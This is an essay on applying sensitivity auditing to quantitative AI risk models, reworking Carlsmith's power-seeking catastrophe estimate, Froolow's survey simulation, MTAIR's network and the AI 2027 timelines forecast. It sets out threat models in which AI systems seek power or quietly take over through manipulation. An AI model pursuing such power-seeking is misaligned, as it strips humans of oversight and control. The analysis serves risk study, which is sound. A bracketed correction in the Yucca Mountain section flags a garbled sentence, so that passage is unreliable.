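# Sensitivity auditing of quantitative AI risk models

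## What sensitivity auditing is and which AI risk models it could test

Sensitivity auditing is a checklist of seven rules for examining mathematical models whose results inform policy. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012; journal version 2013) sets out the rules. They extend sensitivity analysis, the standard technique for finding which of a model's inputs most affect its output, by also examining how the modellers framed the question, which assumptions they left unstated, and whether they chose those assumptions to reach a conclusion they already held.

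Quantitative models of AI risk are an obvious candidate for sensitivity auditing. Some estimate the probability of catastrophe. Others estimate when AI research will be automated, or the speed of the takeoff that might follow, in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Most produce a headline estimate, a single number or date that journalists and policymakers repeat, usually without the assumptions behind it. Jeroen van der Sluijs, one of the 2012 paper's four authors, had seen the same problem with environmental numbers in 1998, when he observed that people in other disciplines drop the caveats and take the figures at face value.

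### Uncertainty analysis and sensitivity analysis

Uncertainty analysis means running a model on many plausible inputs to see how much its output varies. *Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure. The modeller gives every uncertain input a probability distribution that reflects measurement error, natural variation or disagreement among experts, then repeatedly draws a random value for each input and runs the model. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a distribution of outputs instead of a single number.

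Sensitivity analysis aims to find which uncertain inputs cause most of that spread. The quickest method is to vary one input at a time while holding the others at their central values, but this misses interactions between inputs. Suppose harm follows only if two safeguards both fail, and the model multiplies their chances of failure, a and b. With both at 1%, the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000. Raising either one to 50% while leaving the other at 1% increases the chance of harm to 0.5%. A modeller who stopped there would report that the chance of harm stays below 1% whichever input is wrong. But with both at 50%, the chance of harm is 25%. The two separate increases add up to about one percentage point, and the other 24 come from the interaction between a and b.

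Global sensitivity analysis deals with this by varying all the uncertain inputs together and dividing the output's variance among them and their interactions. The usual measure is the Sobol index, which the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' introduced in 1993. For an input x and an output Y, the first-order index is

Var(E[Y | x]) / Var(Y),

the share of the variance in Y that would disappear, on average, if the modeller learned the true value of x and nothing else. In the safeguard example, if a and b can each lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood, each has an index of 3/7, about 43%, and the remaining 1/7 belongs to the interaction.

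One-at-a-time tests miss more of the input space as the number of inputs grows. With two inputs, the tests stay inside the circle that fits in a square, which covers 79% of the square's area. With ten inputs, they stay inside the ball that fits in a ten-dimensional cube, which fills only 0.25% of the cube's volume. Saltelli and colleagues compare varying all the inputs together to checking whether a scaffold of coupled ladders is safe by shaking all the ladders at once, an image they take from Savage's book *The Flaw of Averages*.

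Most modellers still vary only one input at a time. Such local methods dominate practically every discipline, according to Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues (2024) in *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis*. A review of 131 journal articles on real options, a way of valuing investments that leave room to change course, found that most varied one input at a time or did no sensitivity analysis at all. The field already uses advanced mathematics and the software is free, so *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) gives little weight to technical difficulty as an excuse.

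### What analysis could not find at Yucca Mountain

Even a global sensitivity analysis explores only the ranges that the modeller supplies. The standard example is Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury nuclear waste. According to Saltelli and colleagues, engineers assessed the site's safety using a computer model with 286 sub-models. The result depended heavily on how fast water percolates from the surface down to the waste, and the modellers assumed a range of 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year. Researchers then found chlorine-36 from atmospheric nuclear tests at the depth of the repository, which meant that water had reached that depth within decades, at roughly 3 metres a year.

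Every run used a rate of 1 millimetre or less, so no sweep inside the range could have exposed the error, however many inputs were varied together. The error came from a structural assumption, which is a choice about a model's form rather than an input's value. The modellers had treated the rock as a uniform medium, but water was running down the cracks.

Auditors slightly oversimplify this story by comparing a speed with an average flow. The 3 metres a year is how fast the water travels, as Saltelli (2017)
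puts it in a later version of the story, in *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?*. The modellers' range describes the average volume of water passing through a given area. Both are measured in millimetres a year, so they are easy to confuse. The *Chlorine-36 Validation Study at Yucca Mountain, Nevada* describes a finding that "small amounts of water" reached depths of 200 to 300 metres within 50 years, which the US Department of Energy thought serious enough to order an independent check. The average flow is about 5 millimetres a year, according to Bodvarsson (2003), in *Water Flow in the Unsaturated Zone at Yucca Mountain*. The top of the modellers' range was therefore about a fifth of the average flow, and the factor of three thousand applies only to the fastest water.

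Rechard, Birkholzer and colleagues (2014) record in *Unsaturated flow modeling in performance assessments for the Yucca Mountain disposal* that an early assessment tried rates of up to 20 millimetres for a wetter climate. The modellers also considered fractures. In 1991 the project ran a second model, in which water flowed mainly through fractures, alongside the uniform one.

[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "Two other details in their history are more instructive than the famous factor."]

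Uncertainty about percolation usually ranked among the important causes of uncertainty in the safety results. Sensitivity analysis had identified the right input, but it could not show that the range assumed for it was wrong. For the 1995 assessment, the modellers derived the higher of their two ranges, 0.5 to 2 millimetres, from the average of rates observed in the area, excluding one high reading of 13.4. They may have had a good reason to exclude it, but an auditor's job is to find the exclusion and ask why.

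### Where the rules come from

The case for asking such questions comes from post-normal science, an approach to science for policy that Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz developed around 1990. It addresses problems where facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent, and AI catastrophe closely fits this description. Funtowicz and Ravetz argued that experts from a single discipline cannot vouch for the evidence on their own, and that review should include other disciplines and the people whom the decision affects. They also devised a notation that gives each number a "pedigree", a score for how well founded it is.

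Funtowicz co-wrote the 2012 paper. Its title is a line from Manzoni's novel *The Betrothed*, spoken by the hero, Renzo, to a priest who is trying to confuse him with Latin. Saltelli and colleagues think modellers sometimes use mathematics to confuse people in the same way. They quote a 1981 warning that a complex simulation, with "judicious fiddling", will produce almost any behaviour its builders want.

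The European Commission now recommends sensitivity auditing in its guidance on impact assessment. Lo Piano and colleagues point out that, in a dispute, modellers can use it to build models that withstand criticism, and their opponents can use it to challenge those models. They see this as an advantage because each side then has to engage with the other's evidence.

### Seven questions for the builder of an AI risk model

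*Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) has the clearest wording of the rules. The first is to check against a rhetorical use of mathematics. People tend to defer to large models and are reluctant to criticize them, so the auditor asks whether a simpler model would give the same answer. Global water models contain dozens of factors, yet a linear regression on the extent of irrigated land closely approximates their estimates of water withdrawn for irrigation. Similarly, if a forecaster can reproduce a simulation's AI takeoff date with a simple calculation, the auditor would ask what the rest of the simulation is for.

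The second rule is assumption hunting, which means looking for what the modellers assumed without writing it down. A Dutch public health institute once calculated that overhead power lines add 0.4 to 0.5 cases of childhood leukaemia a year. Reviewers later listed 35 assumptions behind the figure. The one they ranked highest was that power lines cause leukaemia, and the ministry had asked for the number on that basis. The most troublesome assumptions were in figures that the institute had taken from other disciplines. AI forecasters also take numbers from elsewhere, including benchmarks, surveys and economics, and an auditor should trace each one to its source.

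The third rule is "garbage in, garbage out". Funtowicz and Ravetz use the phrase for modellers who suppress the uncertainty in their inputs because the output would otherwise be indeterminate, rather than for bad data, as programmers do. Clients who commission a cost-benefit analysis, for example, don't want to hear that a large loss and a large gain are equally likely. Uncertainty can also be inflated, as tobacco companies did over the health effects of smoking to hold off regulation. An auditor of an AI risk model should therefore check whether its builder understated or overstated the uncertainty in any input to get a particular answer, and should be suspicious of any probability of catastrophe given to a decimal place.

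The econometrician Edward Leamer proposed a test in 1990 that detects the first of these tricks and shows the motive for it. A conclusion is sturdy only if the range of assumptions is wide enough to be credible and the resulting range of conclusions is narrow enough to be useful. Suppose a modeller reports that AI research will be automated between 2029 and 2031, after varying the growth rate by 5%. That range is narrow enough to be useful, but the assumption that the growth rate varies so little is not credible. If the growth rate varied as much as the evidence allows, the answer might run from 2028 to 2060, which is credible but not much help to anyone planning for 2030. Leamer later suggested that modellers rarely use global methods because "their honesty seems destructive". Some econometricians have objected that his approach treats all variation in a result as a weakness, including variation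 that the data can explain. That objection is fair where data are plentiful, but data on AI catastrophe are scarce.

Under the fourth rule, modellers should find the assumptions that would most weaken their conclusions if changed, and publish the results before a critic does. Nicholas Stern ran a sensitivity analysis on his review of climate economics only after opponents had contested it, and an analysis published that late looks defensive.

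The fifth rule, transparency, means that an outsider can rerun the model and get the same number. US government guidelines from 2002 set roughly that standard for federal agencies. Publishing code is necessary but not sufficient, because somebody also has to run it, and Saltelli and colleagues concede that researchers have little incentive to reproduce a model unless the issue is already controversial. They also note that demands for transparency can be a pretext for slowing regulators down.

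The sixth rule is to do the right sums, which means modelling the right question. This is harder than calculating correctly. An auditor asks who chose the question and whose concerns it omits. PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, ranks countries by skills useful in a knowledge economy, so its design assumes that schooling is a means to economic growth. Modellers can also choose a question because it is easier to answer than the one that matters. In AI risk, for example, a date for automated coding is much easier to calculate than the chance that people lose control of AI afterwards.

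The audit ends with the technical work, a thorough uncertainty and sensitivity analysis that varies everything at once. Saltelli and colleagues want a single analysis of the one output that matters, covering the whole chain of evidence and treating the choice of scenario as one more thing to vary. Separate results for an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario do not meet that standard.

The rules overlap, and there is no pass mark. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether a range is credible or a question is well chosen. The authors present the list as minimum due diligence and admit that a diligent user may still miss a major blunder.

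### The models to test

The simplest AI risk models are chains of conditional probabilities. The author splits catastrophe into steps, such as someone building a sufficiently capable AI, its goals going wrong, and nobody correcting it in time, then estimates the chance of each step given the earlier ones and multiplies: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. Small shifts in the same direction compound. Lowering every estimate in a six-step chain from 80% to 60% cuts the result from 26% to less than 5%. An auditor would check whether the later estimates assume the earlier steps have happened, and whether the chain omits other routes to the same disaster.

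Trend extrapolations forecast dates, and many rely on the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found that the horizon at 50% success doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025, but every 131 days from 2023 onwards (figures from Tadepalli, 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). A hundredfold increase takes 3.6 years at the slower pace and 2.4 at the faster, so the choice of starting year alone moves the forecast by 14 months. The shape of the curve is a structural assumption, and changing it can move the forecast much further.

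Growth models of takeoff come from the economics of innovation. In these models, better AI adds to research effort and research effort improves AI, but ideas get harder to find. Whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to research, meaning the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Progress slows if this number is below one, but if it is above one, each doubling of efficiency comes faster than the last. The result is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software ever faster without needing more hardware. The central estimates that Tadepalli collects from the literature lie between 0.8 and 4, so they fall on both sides of one.

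Misuse models cover people who use AI to do harm, such as making a biological weapon. The modeller breaks the attack into steps and, because data is lacking for most of them, asks experts how likely an attacker is to complete each step with and without AI. A simulation then combines the answers. The simulation can have no technical flaws and still rely on educated guesses, so the audit has to focus on where the numbers came from.

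Cost-benefit models produce recommendations. Their builders compare the expected gains from AI with the chance of disaster to work out how much risk is worth taking or how long a delay is justified. Several inputs are value judgements that measurement can't settle, such as how much the welfare of future people counts. An auditor can replace one defensible value with another and check whether the recommendation reverses.

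### Partial audits under other names

A search of the web and preprints found no published application of the full seven-rule checklist to a model of AI catastrophe or takeoff. The search did not cover news sites or forums, where an informal application may exist. The nearest use of the name is in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, where Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) test language models for bias rather than audit forecasts about AI. They alter how strongly a concept such as gender is represented in a model's internal activations, then measure how the model's decisions change in tasks such as credit scoring and college admissions. They found that the decisions depended substantially on protected attributes even where ordinary tests suggested little or no dependence.

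AI risk models have received partial audits under other names. Critics recalculate an estimate with different inputs, review the code, rebuild a forecast on another structure or measure a parameter that others had guessed. Tadepalli provides one such audit, of a model Tadepalli built, and it is strong on the seventh rule. In this model, an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. Efficiency is the research output from each unit of compute on tasks AI can already do, and it must outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and if it grows too slowly, the tasks left to humans slow progress. The model expresses each condition as a ratio that must exceed one. With central inputs, the efficiency ratio is 1.07 and the capability ratio is 3.45.

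Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random, 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of draws, and the lower of the two ratios had a 95% interval from 0.44 to 2.21. By Leamer's standard, the model does not support a sturdy conclusion either way, since that interval runs from a clear slowdown to a clear explosion. In the breakdown of the variance, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, and learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interaction between efficiency progress and the other inputs, which one-at-a-time analysis would have missed. Growth in the time horizon, a trend many forecasters watch, accounts for almost none of this uncertainty on its own.

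Tadepalli warns that 49% is the share of draws that produce an explosion, from distributions chosen to span the published evidence, and not the probability of one. People may still be tempted to use it as a headline estimate. Every draw also uses the same form of model, which holds hardware and human staff fixed and omits the compute that experiments consume. Tadepalli states this omission openly, as the second and fifth rules require. But if a shortage of compute for experiments would stop a takeoff, more draws from the same model will not reveal it.

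## Recalculating the probability of AI catastrophe with other inputs

Tadepalli audited a model of takeoff, but among models that estimate the probability of catastrophe, the one critics have reworked most is Joseph Carlsmith's chain of six premises, developed at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that by 2070 humanity permanently loses power to AI systems that people built and could not control. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion, and they make and carry out plans using a model of the world accurate enough to include the effects of gaining power over people.

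Each premise in the table assumes that the earlier ones are true. The last two columns show how the final estimate changes when one input moves by ten percentage points and the other five stay the same.

| Premise | Carlsmith's input | Estimate if this input rises | Estimate if this input falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
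| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% (capped at 100%) | 4.6% |

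The six inputs multiply to 5.1%, which Carlsmith reports as about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that don't fit the premises.

The two inputs of 40% account for most of Carlsmith's doubt that a catastrophe will happen. On the third premise, he expected perfectly safe systems to be very hard to build, but he also expected testing to catch many dangerous ones, and liability and regulation to make companies wary of the rest. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars in damage, the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the defeat of humanity. The first input, by contrast, comes from forecasts of AI progress made elsewhere, and Carlsmith tells readers with different forecasts to use their own. Someone who is now certain that such systems will be feasible by 2070 gets 7.9% if the other inputs stay the same.

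### One input or all six

Changing any single input by ten points moves Carlsmith's 5% estimate only within the range 3.9% to 6.4%. The estimate varies more if all the inputs change in the same direction, and someone who thinks Carlsmith's probability for one premise is too low will often think the same about the others. Raising all six inputs by ten points, with the last capped at 100%, gives 12.7%, while lowering them all by ten points gives 1.6%.

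Adding up the one-at-a-time results does not give these figures. The six separate rises total 5.1 points, which would take the estimate to 10.2%, and the other 2.5 points appear only when the inputs rise together. The six separate falls total 5.3 points, which is more than the whole estimate, so subtracting them would give a negative probability of catastrophe.

Carlsmith varied the inputs together and got about 1% with low-end values for every premise and about 40% with high-end values. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on what he had been thinking about. These results are in a footnote, but he published them with the estimate, before any critic asked, as the fourth rule of sensitivity auditing requires. The 5% estimate is not sturdy by Leamer's test, and Carlsmith himself calls it unstable and asks readers to hold it lightly.

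In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing the change gives no new inputs, so an outsider can't rerun the calculation or see which beliefs changed. The revised figure therefore does worse than the original on the fifth rule, transparency. Raising both of the 40% inputs to 56% would be enough to pass 10%, and so would raising each of the first five inputs by about a seventh. The first option concerns only the difficulty of building safe systems and of containing unsafe ones, while the second also implies that the systems will arrive sooner.

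Open Philanthropy also asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities for the six premises. The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) loaded the answers into an interactive model for *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* and reports the reviewers' median estimate as 9.15%. The spread matters more than the median because the lowest and highest estimates are about six orders of magnitude apart. A few reviewers left premises blank because they did not accept how Carlsmith had divided the problem.

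A reviewer can reach an estimate far from Carlsmith's without taking an extreme view of any one premise. Ben Garfinkel, one of the reviewers, gave the six premises probabilities of 30%, 80%, 15%, 50%, 30% and 75%. He agreed with Carlsmith on the second premise and differed most on the first, by 35 points. The product of his probabilities is 0.4%, about a thirteenth of Carlsmith's.

### How a survey average of 19% became 1.6%

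In 2022 a health economist who writes as Froolow ran a fuller uncertainty analysis of the model. The resulting essay, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, was entered in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that offered prizes for essays that changed its mind about AI. The fund had said that an estimate as low as 3% would count as a major change.

Froolow's inputs came from 42 readers of three websites where AI risk is a regular topic: Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Fourteen of them described themselves as at least marginally expert. The survey used a slightly different chain of premises. It assumed that advanced AI would be invented, dropped the 2070 deadline, and added a premise that nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task, to separate accidents from misuse. The average answers were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, which multiply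 to 18.7%. When asked directly for the overall risk, respondents gave an average of 23.2%. The self-described experts' figures were higher on both measures, at 29.6% and 39.1%.

The sampling method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humans have found no alien civilizations. For each of the six premises, Froolow drew one respondent's answer at random, independently of the other draws, and then multiplied the six answers. After 5,000 repetitions, about half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Froolow's headline estimate of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, calculated by averaging the logarithm of p/(1 − p) across the products and converting the result back to a probability.

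The essay's explanation is that low and high answers do not cancel out. A single answer of 10% cuts the product by nine-tenths, and no later answer can restore it, because even 100% leaves the product unchanged. This correctly explains why so many of the products are small, but not the fall from 18.7% to 1.6%, which comes entirely from switching between kinds of average.

The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 products is about 9.65%. When a reader asked, Froolow also multiplied the arithmetic means of the six inputs without sampling and got 9.74%. The small gap comes from sampling noise and skipped questions, so the simulation barely changed the estimate when both methods used arithmetic means. The 18.7% estimate was higher because each of its six inputs was a geometric mean of odds, which gives extra weight to answers close to 100%. Froolow got the lower estimate of 1.6% by applying the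 same kind of average to the products, many of which were close to zero.

### The mean and the median of a product

An example with two premises shows why the simulation could not have changed the mean. Suppose the right probability for each premise is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, so the mean for each is 40%. If the two probabilities are independent, there are four equally likely products: 4%, 12%, 12% and 36%. Their median is 12%, but their mean is 16%, the same result as ignoring the uncertainty and multiplying 40% by 40%.

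The result for the mean is general. When x and y are independent, the chance of any pair of values is the chance of the one times the chance of the other, so the sum over all pairs splits into two separate sums:

E[xy] = Σ x·y·P(x)·P(y) = (Σ x·P(x)) × (Σ y·P(y)) = E[x] × E[y].

The same argument holds for three or more independent inputs. If Carlsmith's six inputs are independent and the mean of each doesn't change, the mean of their product stays at 5.1%, however wide the uncertainty about them.

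Unlike the mean, the median can change when the inputs become more uncertain but their means stay the same. Most combinations of six uncertain numbers include at least one low one, which makes the product small, and the few combinations without any produce a long tail of large values. In MTAIR's model, widening the uncertainty around all six of Carlsmith's inputs lowered the median from 5% to about 0.75%. The mean also fell very slightly, because the model kept each input's median fixed instead of its mean. The median does fall with the kind of spread that surveys of AI risk produce, but *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* goes too far in stating that it falls whatever the shape of the uncertainty. If each of six inputs has a 5% chance of being zero and is otherwise a little above its mean, the median of the product rises by 36%.

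Greater uncertainty about AI shouldn't by itself imply lower risk, and the same mathematics can raise the median risk when the model is structured differently. Some researchers think disaster is the default and that several things must all go right to avoid it. Nate Soares, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, argues along these lines. A model based on this view multiplies probabilities to get the chance of survival. If survival needs two successes, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, the median chance of survival is 12% and the mean is 16%, so the median risk is 88% and the mean risk is 84%. The uncertainty raises the median risk in this model, but it doesn't change the mean in either model.

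### When the inputs are wrong together

All of this assumes independence. In general,

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y),

where the covariance is positive if x tends to be high when y is high. Return to the two premises, and suppose that either both deserve 20% or both deserve 60%. The product is then 4% or 36%, and its mean is 20% instead of 16%. If one deserves 60% exactly when the other deserves 20%, the product is always 12%.

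The covariance is between errors in the inputs. A forecaster who is too optimistic about how hard it is to build a safe system may well be too optimistic about how well governments would respond to an unsafe one, since both answers may reflect one general view of how competent people and institutions are. Dependence between the premises themselves is a separate issue, which Carlsmith allows for by making each probability conditional on the earlier steps. For example, AI systems that cause a trillion dollars of damage are more likely to go on to take over than systems that cause none.

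With six premises, a shared error of this sort has a large effect. If one forecaster answers 20% to every premise and another answers 80%, their products are 0.006% and 26.2%, with a mean of 13.1%. If a simulation instead draws each answer at random from either forecaster, each input averages 50% and the mean product is 1.6%. Most of the simulated forecasters agree with the pessimist on about three premises and with the optimist on the rest, a view that neither original forecaster holds.

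When Froolow kept each survey respondent's six answers together, the arithmetic mean of the products was about 17.3%, compared with 9.7% when the answers were shuffled. The geometric mean of the odds was 2.3%, compared with 1.6%. Froolow accepted that the method handles correlation badly but thought an error of this size tolerable when the underlying uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. That is reasonable for the geometric mean but harder to accept for the arithmetic mean, which nearly doubles when correlation is included.

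The 1.6% estimate is also sensitive to a few very low answers. Another reader suggested dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, as some forecasting groups routinely do. When Froolow tried this, the estimate rose to about 7%, well above the 3% that the Future Fund would have counted as a major change. Neither version is obviously right, because a respondent who answers 1% may have thought harder than anyone else or may have misread the question.

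### Which average suits which decision

The arithmetic mean is the right number for someone who has to act now on a single probability. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%. The overall chance of catastrophe is then just over 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 1.6%. An insurer who set premiums using the 1.6% figure would go bankrupt. A government also needs the arithmetic mean when it weighs the cost of a safety measure against the expected harm the measure prevents.

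The median is instead the value that the risk is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. In some problems, such as the search for aliens, this kind of quantity is the one that matters. Astronomers use the Drake equation to estimate the number of civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying uncertain factors. To explain why humans see no others, they need the chance that this number is below one. That chance grows as the factors become more uncertain, even if the mean number of civilizations stays high. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord were right to conclude that an empty sky is less surprising than it seems. Their method does not carry over to Carlsmith's question, because a probability of catastrophe is already the number to act on, and averaging over uncertainty about it just gives another probability.

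Geometric averaging is easier to justify for combining several people's forecasts of the same event, and it has done well in tests of forecasting. But it should then be applied to forecasts that people actually hold. For the 42 respondents, those are their overall estimates, which averaged 23.2%, rather than the 5,000 products of shuffled answers.

Froolow cares more about the full distribution than about the 1.6%, and the essay's case is stronger here. If the risk could be either tiny or enormous, it can be worth finding out which before choosing a policy. Froolow compares this to owning a house in a district where one bad electrician did some of the wiring. A house he wired has a 50% chance of fire each year, and any other has a 1% chance. The owner should find out who did the wiring before deciding whether to sell, because the average risk is a poor guide. In the survey data, the fifth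 premise, on whether AI systems that seek power could go on to disempower humanity, best separated products below 3% from products above 35%. That suggests funding research on containment. Oddly, the essay's opening summary names a different question as the best separator: whether it will be easy to align AI, meaning to make its goals match what its developers intend.

The weak point in Froolow's argument is that it treats a spread of opinions as a spread of possible worlds. Froolow concludes that "it is more probable than not" that the real risk is below 3%, because about half of the products were. But two respondents could both answer 50% for different reasons. The first might think the outcome depends on luck, while the second thinks alignment will prove either almost trivial or almost hopeless and can't tell which. Only the second believes in low-risk and high-risk worlds, yet their survey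 answers are the same. The advice to investigate first is sound if the second respondent is typical, but if the first is, there may be nothing to find out.

### Rebuilding the chain as a race and as a network

Changing the inputs does not change the model's structure. Carlsmith's model estimates the probability that AI passes every hurdle by a deadline, but it does not model when each step happens and ignores whether something else happens first. Froolow examined this structural assumption in a follow-up essay, which treats the future as a race between three outcomes: AI escapes control and causes a catastrophe, researchers solve alignment so completely that the danger disappears, or an unrelated disaster occurs, such as a pandemic, a permanent world dictatorship or the deliberate misuse of AI. Froolow's model gives each step a duration as well as a probability, and the first outcome to occur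 determines the result.

Froolow kept every probability fixed at its mean and sampled only the timings, again from the survey, so that any change in the result would come from the new structure. The risk from out-of-control AI fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%. The 9.8% starting point is the arithmetic mean, which the first essay had passed over in favour of 1.6%.

The timings mattered because averaging had hidden disagreement about the order of events. The median respondent expected a catastrophe, if one came, between 2054 and 2057, and a solution to alignment in 2060. In a model built on those medians, the solution always arrives slightly too late. But about 20% of respondents expected the solution first, and sampling includes their view in a proportionate share of the runs. The date of AI's invention matters for the same reason. Moving it from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the risk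 in this model.

Part of the reduction comes from nuclear war, dictatorship and other disasters that happen before an AI catastrophe can, so it is not all good news. The result also depends on a new structural assumption, that researchers solve alignment in one step and reduce the risk to zero. Froolow doubts this and concedes that Carlsmith's simpler model avoids the issue by leaving it out. If alignment instead comes in partial steps that have to be redone as AI improves, research never permanently removes the risk, and the reduction is smaller.

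MTAIR's reconstruction is larger but changes the core less. It represents the argument as a network of about 150 linked elements, so a user can change any assumption and see how that affects the rest. Its core still multiplies the same six inputs and treats them as independent. When the model fits a distribution to the reviewers' answers on each premise and samples from it, the median is below 1%, with a 10% chance of a result above 15%. The reviewers' own median was 9.15%. This pattern is expected when uncertain inputs are multiplied, so it isn't separate evidence that the risk is low.

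The main addition is a second set of arguments that do not depend on Carlsmith's chain of premises. Users can consider how past predictions of doom have turned out, how well futurists have forecast new technologies, and what happened to other species when a more intelligent one appeared. They then decide how much weight to give these comparisons relative to the premises. The weights determine how far the estimate moves, but the model does not specify what they should be. Researchers at a workshop on the model recommended equal weights, which would give half of the total weight to considerations that no one has broken down into steps.

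Participants in the same workshop thought the fourth premise, which requires a trillion dollars of visible damage before a takeover, fitted poorly with a quiet takeover. In that scenario, AI systems gain control through manipulation and economic pressure, or because people legally hand them power. A network that keeps the six premises also omits this scenario.

### The objection to long chains

Some critics think the number of premises has itself pushed the estimate down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, in which an author can make almost any claim look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a modest-sounding probability. Carlsmith takes the objection seriously and describes two biases behind it. People struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have really come true, so they judge the later ones by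 today's world. They are also reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding even a nearly certain premise lowers the estimate too much.

A comment on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* illustrates the second bias. An author could add any number of conditions to a forecast, such as that the universe has not collapsed by then. If forecasters are too modest to give any condition a probability above 99%, ten such conditions lower the probability of a certain event to about 90%. With a ceiling of 95%, they lower it to about 60%. The commenter merged Carlsmith's last three premises into one because separating them had not made the question any easier to judge.

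A related complaint is that catastrophe might occur even if one of the premises is false. For example, somebody might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives that the second premise requires. Carlsmith agrees with the complaint and describes his estimate as a lower bound for that reason.

He replies to the concern about biases that short arguments have a matching fault, because someone who forecasts the conclusion in one go may overlook how many separate things have to happen, and some events do need many steps. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He acknowledges that this is weak evidence, because he already knew the six-premise answer and tried to make the versions consistent. However, the last three premises of the six-premise version multiply to 25%, and he put the single premise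 that merges them at 20%. If splitting the argument had lowered his numbers, the merged figure should have been higher than 25%.

Froolow's survey offers a better test, because respondents answered six separate questions and also estimated the overall probability directly. Froolow compared the average direct estimate of 23.2% with the 18.7% from multiplying the six average answers, and judged them consistent. But the 18.7% is a product of group averages, which no individual gave. The appropriate comparison is to multiply each person's answers first, then average the products in the same way as the direct estimates. This gives the 2.3% already mentioned, a tenth of the same people's average direct estimate. Some of the gap comes from a few respondents whose products were close to zero, because the geometric mean is very sensitive to such values, and some answers were missing. Even so, the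 gap is in the direction the objection predicts.

It doesn't show which of the two figures is closer to the truth. The respondents may have been too cautious at each step, or their direct estimates may have ignored how many steps there were. Froolow tried a version with only four premises, and the geometric mean barely changed, but that version regrouped the existing answers instead of collecting new ones, so it could not have detected either mistake. A proper test would randomly assign forecasters to a short or a long version of the argument. If the long version produced lower estimates, the difference would measure the effect of splitting the argument into more steps, and an auditor could correct for it. As a rough illustration, if caution had lowered each of Carlsmith's original inputs by ten percentage points, the corrected estimate would be the 12.7% calculated earlier, which is consistent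 with the figure of more than 10% he later adopted.

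## Checking the AI 2027 timelines model against its code and the record

The timelines model behind *AI 2027* can already be checked against events, whereas Carlsmith's estimate can't be until about 2070. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI could become superintelligent during 2027, and almost a million people visited its website within a few weeks. 2027 became its headline estimate, although the forecasters considered it only the single most likely year and their medians were somewhat later.

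The dates come from a supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), released with the simulation's code. It forecasts when the leading AI company will first have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. The forecast assumes that no war, pandemic or regulation slows AI down.

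### Two routes to a superhuman coder

The simpler of the two methods extends METR's time-horizon trend. It starts at 15 minutes, the length of task that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, completed 80% of the time. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's figures of 7 months for 2019–2025 and 3.5 months since 2024. In 45% of Eli Lifland's runs and 40% of Nikola Jurkovic's, growth is superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. In another 10% of runs, each doubling takes 10% longer, and in the rest the doubling time stays constant.

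A run continues until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland put the required horizon at ten years of human work, and Jurkovic put it at a month and a half. The simulation then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models internally than they have released. It also shortens the wait to account for AI speeding up AI research along the way.

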